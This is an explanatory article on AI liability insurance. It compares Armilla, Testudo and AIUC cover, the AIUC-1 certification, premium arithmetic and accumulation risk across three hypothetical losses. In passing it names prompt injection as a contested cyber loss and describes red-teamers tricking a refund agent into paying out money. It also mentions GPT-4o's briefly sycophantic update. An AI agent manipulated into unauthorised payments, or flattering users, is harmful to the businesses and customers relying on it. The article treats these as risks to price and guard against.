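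The answer depends partly on whether this manipulation, known as prompt injection, is a cyber event. The attacker never stole a password or broke into a server. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites prompt injection as a case where cyber wording is contested, because an insurer could dispute that it is "unauthorized access" to a computer system.

| Loss | If the manipulation is a cyber event | If it is not |
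|---|---|---|
| Leaked tax records, $400,000 | Chaucer | Armilla, as a data leak without a breach |
| Claims over the wrong deadline, $150,000 | Probably Armilla | Armilla |
| Lost income, $50,000 | Chaucer | Possibly Chaucer, as an outage |

The "probably" is there because the announcement can be read two ways. If losses are allocated by harm, claims over the bad advice would go to Armilla, because a model's output caused the clients' losses. But the announcement also says Armilla's part covers losses "where no cyber event has occurred". If that condition applies to the whole incident, the advice claims would go to Chaucer's E&O cover or go unpaid. Armilla's old warranty excluded adversarial attacks, and if the liability policy kept that exclusion, the same claims could fail for a second reason. The companies have not published the allocation rules, which would presumably settle both points.

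Chaucer carries risk on both sides of the arrangement, so it should have less reason to dispute the split than two unrelated insurers would. It would still have some reason to, because Axis and Convex share the cost of Armilla's policy.

### Testudo prices from lawsuits

Testudo, another Lloyd's coverholder, began underwriting in January 2026 and bases its prices on lawsuits instead of tests. Its founder, George Lewin-Smith, told American Banker that the company updates a record of generative AI lawsuits every day and builds pricing models from it. Testudo does not require an audit, and he told Ross (2026) that it can quote within an hour from basic facts about the customer's business, AI model supplier and use of the model.

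It makes sense to count lawsuits for a policy that pays for them, and they provide information that accuracy tests lack about which errors people sue over. However, Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* calls Testudo's dataset "still thin". The public record also doesn't match Testudo's customers well. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) summarizes a study of a separate litigation database by the research organization RAND, in which 150 of 249 generative AI suits concerned intellectual property or improper training by developers. Testudo said before its launch that it would not insure developers, or vendors that customize foundation models. It covers businesses that use other companies' AI, and by RAND's count fewer than 100 suits could provide much information about them.

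Lewin-Smith would answer that a business takes on some of the copyright risk when it adopts a model trained on copyrighted material. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about future lawsuits.

Testudo's advertised cover closely matches the CGL exclusions. In its 2025 description of the planned policy, Big “I” listed bodily injury, property damage, defamation, intellectual property infringement, data disclosure and financial loss from AI errors. The limit was $8.5 million at launch, according to Insurance Insider US's *Testudo launches AI-focused GL cover backed by Lloyd's*. It rose to $9.25 million when the insurers Atrium and QBE joined Apollo in carrying the risk.

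A Testudo spokesman said that companies want "zero gaps", but the policy leaves one because it covers only claims that arrive while it is in force (a "claims-made" policy), whereas a CGL policy usually goes by the date of the injury. If the shelf in loss 1 falls in 2026 and the customer sues in 2028, a 2026 CGL policy without the exclusion would still apply, but a Testudo policy that the company dropped in 2027 normally would not.

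### Would Armilla pay for the three losses?

Armilla has not published its policy wording or a specimen form, so nobody outside the parties can say for certain what the policy covers. It sells through surplus lines insurers, so the wording is unlikely to appear in state filings. RAND found no standalone AI policies in the filings of licensed insurers, so there is no close substitute to read. Armilla warns that the descriptions on its website do not change any policy. The table therefore compares what each company advertises.

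| | Armilla | Testudo |
|---|---|---|
| Loss 1: AI-written instructions injure a customer | Unclear: bodily injury is not on its list | Advertised |
| Loss 2: AI-written advertising defames a rival | Advertised | Advertised |
| Loss 3: chatbot's answer costs a client money | Advertised, but one error may not be enough | Advertised |

Loss 1 is the hardest to judge because Armilla's current list of covers includes damage to other people's property but does not mention bodily injury. On that basis, the policy might pay for a television that the falling shelf smashes but not for the customer's broken arm. Yet when Armilla raised its limit in January 2026, it said that the policy "now extends to include traditional General Liability coverages", and bodily injury is the most familiar of these. The policy may exclude bodily injury, or the web page may just not list every cover. A shelving company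 that has lost its CGL cover for AI-related injuries would need written confirmation that the policy covers them before relying on it.

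## The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and pricing from audits and tests

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that launched publicly in July 2025, tests AI before insuring it, as Armilla does. But AIUC also wrote the standard it tests against and certifies the systems that pass. It insures AI agents, which work with little human supervision on tasks such as answering calls, placing orders or moving money.

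### A standard, an audit and a policy

The standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 requirements covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Zeltser explains how a vendor gets certified. The vendor chooses an audit firm from those AIUC has accredited, of which Schellman was the first. The auditor collects evidence and writes a report each year. AIUC runs the technical tests itself, repeats them every quarter and issues the certificate.

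The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) insures both AI vendors and their customers against agent failures and offers better terms for safer systems, according to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025). Leung and colleagues list AIUC's coverage limit as $50 million, twice Armilla's.

AIUC does not seem to have named the insurers that would pay a claim. Leung and colleagues describe it as a managing general agent (MGA), which means that, like Armilla, it sells policies on behalf of the insurers that carry the risk. They place it among the MGAs that use Lloyd's-backed insurers but don't name those insurers. In July 2026 AIUC staff published a report on AI insurance, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), with co-authors from the insurers QBE and Generali, but this does not show that either insurer backs AIUC's policies.

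### The ElevenLabs policy

On February 11, 2026, ElevenLabs (2026), which sells AI voice agents for customer support and sales, announced the first policy based on AIUC-1 certification. The policy covers financial loss from hallucinations and data leakage, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). ElevenLabs gives the example of an agent that tells a customer something false. Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, but the company did not say how many they failed. It also did not publish the policy's limit, exclusions or wording, and it identified the insurers only as "leading insurers".

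It isn't clear whether the policy also protects businesses that build agents on ElevenLabs' platform. ElevenLabs says such agents are up to 75% of the way to certification, which suggests these businesses have to finish the process themselves before they can buy cover. One customer, whose agent handles property inquiries, finished in four weeks.

The details of the cover have become little clearer since. Neely (2026) reported in September that AIUC had raised $40 million. Fortune (2025) had reported a first funding round of $15 million. This money may help AIUC grow, but policyholders depend on the unnamed insurers to pay their claims.

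### What an auditor checks

One AIUC-1 control, D001, deals with hallucinations. According to Trout and colleagues, it prescribes safeguards such as citations that users can check and a groundedness filter, which compares an agent's answer with trusted documents before the user sees it. Prediction Guard, which sells this kind of check, quotes the required evidence as "code or configuration showing groundedness validation".

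Suppose the accounting firm in loss 3 wants to certify its chatbot. The auditor would look for a filter in the code that compares each deadline with the firm's tax calendar. Finding it would show that the filter exists, but not that it works. AIUC-1 certification therefore also requires passing third-party evaluations. An evaluator might ask the chatbot hundreds of questions about deadlines and count the false answers. Even after the chatbot passes, the filter will approve wrong dates if the firm loads the wrong year's calendar.

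AIUC-1 is stricter than other standards and requires agents to reach set scores. ISO 42001 does not mention hallucinations, and the US government's AI risk framework only recommends safeguards against them. Trout and colleagues compare requiring set scores to measuring a car's braking distance instead of checking whether it has brakes.

An AIUC-1 certificate applies only to the system the vendor submitted. The standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what to certify. Zeltser advises buyers to check which model versions, tools and data the audit covered.

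### A formula for the premium

AIUC has not published its prices or its method of setting them. Trout and colleagues propose a "schematic" formula, but they don't say that AIUC uses it:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the average cost of a claim. Probability is the chance of a claim per unit of use, such as a conversation, and exposure is the amount of use. The system factor adjusts for features such as safeguards and human oversight. The sector factor adjusts for differences between industries; for example, mistakes in finance tend to cost more than mistakes in retail inventory. The accumulation loading accounts for the risk that one cause produces claims from many policyholders at once.

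Suppose a company's voice agent handles 2 million conversations a year, one in 500,000 leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $50,000. The insurer expects four claims a year, costing $200,000 in total. It applies a system factor of 0.8 for good safeguards, a sector factor of 1.2 and an accumulation loading of 1.25, and it wants a 20% margin:

$200,000 × 0.8 × 1.2 × 1.25 = $240,000

$240,000 ÷ (1 − 0.20) = $300,000

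The formula has no term for expenses, such as brokers' commissions and the cost of testing, so either the 20% margin has to cover them or the premium has to be higher.

The system factor here is a 20% discount. For comparison, cyber insurers offer up to 25% off for excellent security, and nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports.

Trout and colleagues want insurers to measure exposure by how much a company uses its AI, because revenue is a crude substitute. If the company's agent went from 2 million to 10 million conversations, expected claims would rise from $200,000 to $1 million before any adjustments, even if the company's revenue stayed the same.

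### What 3,000 clean tests can prove

The claim probability of 1 in 500,000 is the hardest number in this calculation to justify. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers use performance evaluations until they have enough claims data. These evaluations simulate the agent's normal work and measure how often it fails.

Suppose testers run 3,000 independent simulated conversations and the agent never fails. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, it would still pass all 3,000 about 5% of the time, because 0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05. The 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, 2 million conversations would produce 2,000 failures. If every failure led to a $50,000 claim, the expected loss would be $100 million instead of $200,000.

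Directly supporting a failure rate of 1 in 500,000 would take about 1.5 million test conversations without a failure. The insurer might have to repeat the tests whenever the vendor changed the model.

ElevenLabs' 5,835 tests average about 417 per risk category. Even if the agents had no failures in a category with that many tests, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1 in 140. The tests were also adversarial, so they don't measure how often the agents fail with ordinary customers.

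Most failures don't lead to claims, which helps the insurer. If an agent fails in one of every 1,000 conversations and one of every 500 failures leads to a claim, the insurer can expect one claim per 500,000 conversations. But, as with Armilla's accuracy tests, the insurer has to get the one-in-500 figure from claims or complaints, the kind of data it lacked in the first place.

### Why test at all?

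Trout and colleagues argue that tests still have two advantages over past claims. First, a test measures a particular system, whereas industry-wide claims data average over agents with very different safeguards. They cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from several companies' models. The results varied widely, although the models were about equally capable. Second, a test measures the system as it is now. Claims data can take a year or more to reach an insurer's pricing, by which time the vendor may have replaced the model.

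These are good reasons to use tests to rank customers. An agent that fails 30 of 3,000 trials is almost certainly less reliable than one that fails three, and an insurer can reasonably charge more to insure it. Working out from the tests what either premium should be is much harder.

The paper also cites cyber insurance, where the quarter of insurers with the lowest loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) did far better than the market average. It attributes their results to careful selection of customers and help with security. This is fairly weak evidence, because a group picked for its low losses would beat the average even if its members had only been lucky.

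They give red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to break a system, a separate purpose, which is to estimate how bad a failure could get. If testers can trick a refund agent into paying out $500 but never more, the insurer has some reason to expect small claims. If they can make it pay $500,000, the insurer should charge more or insist on better controls.

Rare, large claims can greatly affect the price. In the example above, if one claim in 500 cost $25 million, the average claim would be about $100,000 and the premium would roughly double. At four claims a year, that customer would have such a claim about once every 125 years, so its own claims history would probably not reveal the risk.

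A failed attack doesn't prove that a better one would fail. An enforced limit is more reliable. If the payment system rejects any refund above $500, an attacker can't get a larger one by persuading the agent, but may be able to get many smaller ones. Trout and colleagues make a similar distinction between defenses that block attacks by design and filters that a creative attacker can bypass, and want insurers to reflect the difference in their prices.

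### One company writes the standard and sells the policy

AIUC could lose both certification and insurance business if its tests are too strict. Zeltser compares AIUC to credit rating agencies, which charge the companies they rate and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. He also cites Zack Korman's argument that AIUC has a conflict of interest at every step.

AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC directly. How much this matters depends on contracts that AIUC has not published. Insurers that work with an MGA normally pay the claims, so losses may affect AIUC only later, through lower commissions or the loss of an insurer's backing. The argument also doesn't apply to a vendor that buys a certificate but no insurance.

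AIUC's other safeguards are the outside auditors, the quarterly retests and a public standard that anyone can criticize. The auditors are only a partial check, because AIUC runs the technical tests itself and vendors can favor auditors with a reputation for leniency. An insurer could deal with the conflict more directly by paying an unrelated laboratory to repeat some of the tests.

Trout and colleagues point out that insurers have set safety standards before. In 1894, several property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories, which developed standards for electrical equipment and tested products against them. AIUC-1, by contrast, belongs to a single company that sells insurance. Trout and several co-authors work for that company, AIUC, a conflict of interest that their report discloses where it compares AIUC-1 with rival standards.

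### When policyholders share a model

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80% of the foundation models that businesses build on, according to Trout and colleagues. A fault in one of these models could affect thousands of businesses at once. In 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then reversed the change about a week later because many users found the model sycophantic.

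Suppose an insurer has 100 customers like the one in the premium example. The accumulation loading adds $60,000 to each premium, or $6 million a year in total. If a faulty update costs 60 of them $2 million each, the insurer owes $120 million, equal to 20 years of loadings.

Trout and colleagues name two things that reduce this risk. Each provider offers several families of models with different weaknesses, and most developers keep a rival provider's model as a backup. A backup works well when a model goes offline but is less useful when the model keeps running and gives wrong answers that nobody notices.

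The paper considers accumulation risk low or manageable for now but expects that to change quickly. Without a major loss to study, an insurer has little basis for choosing a loading of 1.25 rather than, for example, 2. It also may not know how many of its customers use the same model. AIUC has recommended that the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, add common indicators of exposure to widely shared AI systems.

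### Excluding failures of the underlying model

For now, Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures of upstream foundation models, including hallucinations, outages and systemic defects. This would protect insurers from a single fault that affects many policyholders at once, but it would also remove much of what customers expect AI insurance to cover.

In loss 3, the exclusion would apply if the underlying model invented the filing deadline. If the firm had given the chatbot an outdated tax calendar, the exclusion would not apply and the policy might pay. A firm that kept its documents up to date could therefore be worse off than one that didn't.

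The insurer and the firm would also have to agree on what caused the mistake. Trout and colleagues suggest that an investigator could ask the model the same question without the firm's software, then check the firm's training data, instructions and retrieved documents. But a language model may answer the same question differently each time, so the mistake might not recur. A mistake may also have two causes, as when the model invents a date and the firm's filter fails to catch it.

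The paper acknowledges that finding the cause is "often impossible without proper technical logs and controls", and predicts that few claims will be large enough to justify using the logs. In loss 3, the investigation could easily cost more than the client's penalty.

A narrower exclusion could apply only to failures that affect many policyholders at once. Some insurers already exclude large-scale outages at model providers, and Leung and colleagues expect others to set separate limits for accumulated losses. Either approach could leave the chatbot's isolated mistake covered. AIUC has not said publicly whether its policies exclude upstream failures.

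### Comparing what insurers advertise

Leung and colleagues compared 26 insurance products and exclusions against 55 AI threats, such as prompt injection and model drift. Three people coded each combination using public materials. They coded AIUC as covering 44 threats, Armilla's liability policy 30, Testudo's 22 and aiSure 12.

These counts measure what companies claim in public. A threat named on a product page counts as covered, even if the policy has conditions or exclusions. A broad phrase such as "AI Agent Failure" counts for every threat it plausibly includes, so a vague description can score higher than a precise one. The researchers therefore call their counts upper bounds.

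Some of the threats also overlap. The list has separate entries for prompt injection and prompt injection hidden in a document or web page, which almost always occur together for insurance purposes. AIUC's higher score doesn't show that it would pay more claims than Armilla, and aiSure's score is low partly because its product is narrower and precisely described.

The number of products that cover a threat is a poor guide to how common it is. A companion study of 3,054 public AI incidents found none involving model drift, which seven products cover. Only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Drift may be missing from the records because a gradual loss of accuracy rarely makes the news.

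### Would AIUC pay for the three losses?

AIUC's public materials name hallucinations, intellectual property infringement and data leakage as covered.

| | AIUC's advertised cover |
|---|---|
| Loss 1: AI-written instructions injure a customer | Unclear: bodily injury is not among the named risks |
| Loss 2: AI-written advertising defames a rival | Unclear: a hallucination may cause it, but defamation is not named |
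| Loss 3: chatbot's answer costs a client money | Advertised, unless the policy excludes errors by the underlying model |

The shelving company in losses 1 and 2 might not qualify for the insurance, because it uses a language model to draft text that its staff publish, and AIUC might not treat a drafting tool as an agent.

Loss 3 closely resembles ElevenLabs' example of an agent that gives a customer false information. Unlike Armilla's at launch, AIUC's public descriptions don't require the agent to have become less accurate, so a single wrong deadline might be enough for coverage. The accounting firm would still need its own policy, or written confirmation that its chatbot vendor's policy covers it.
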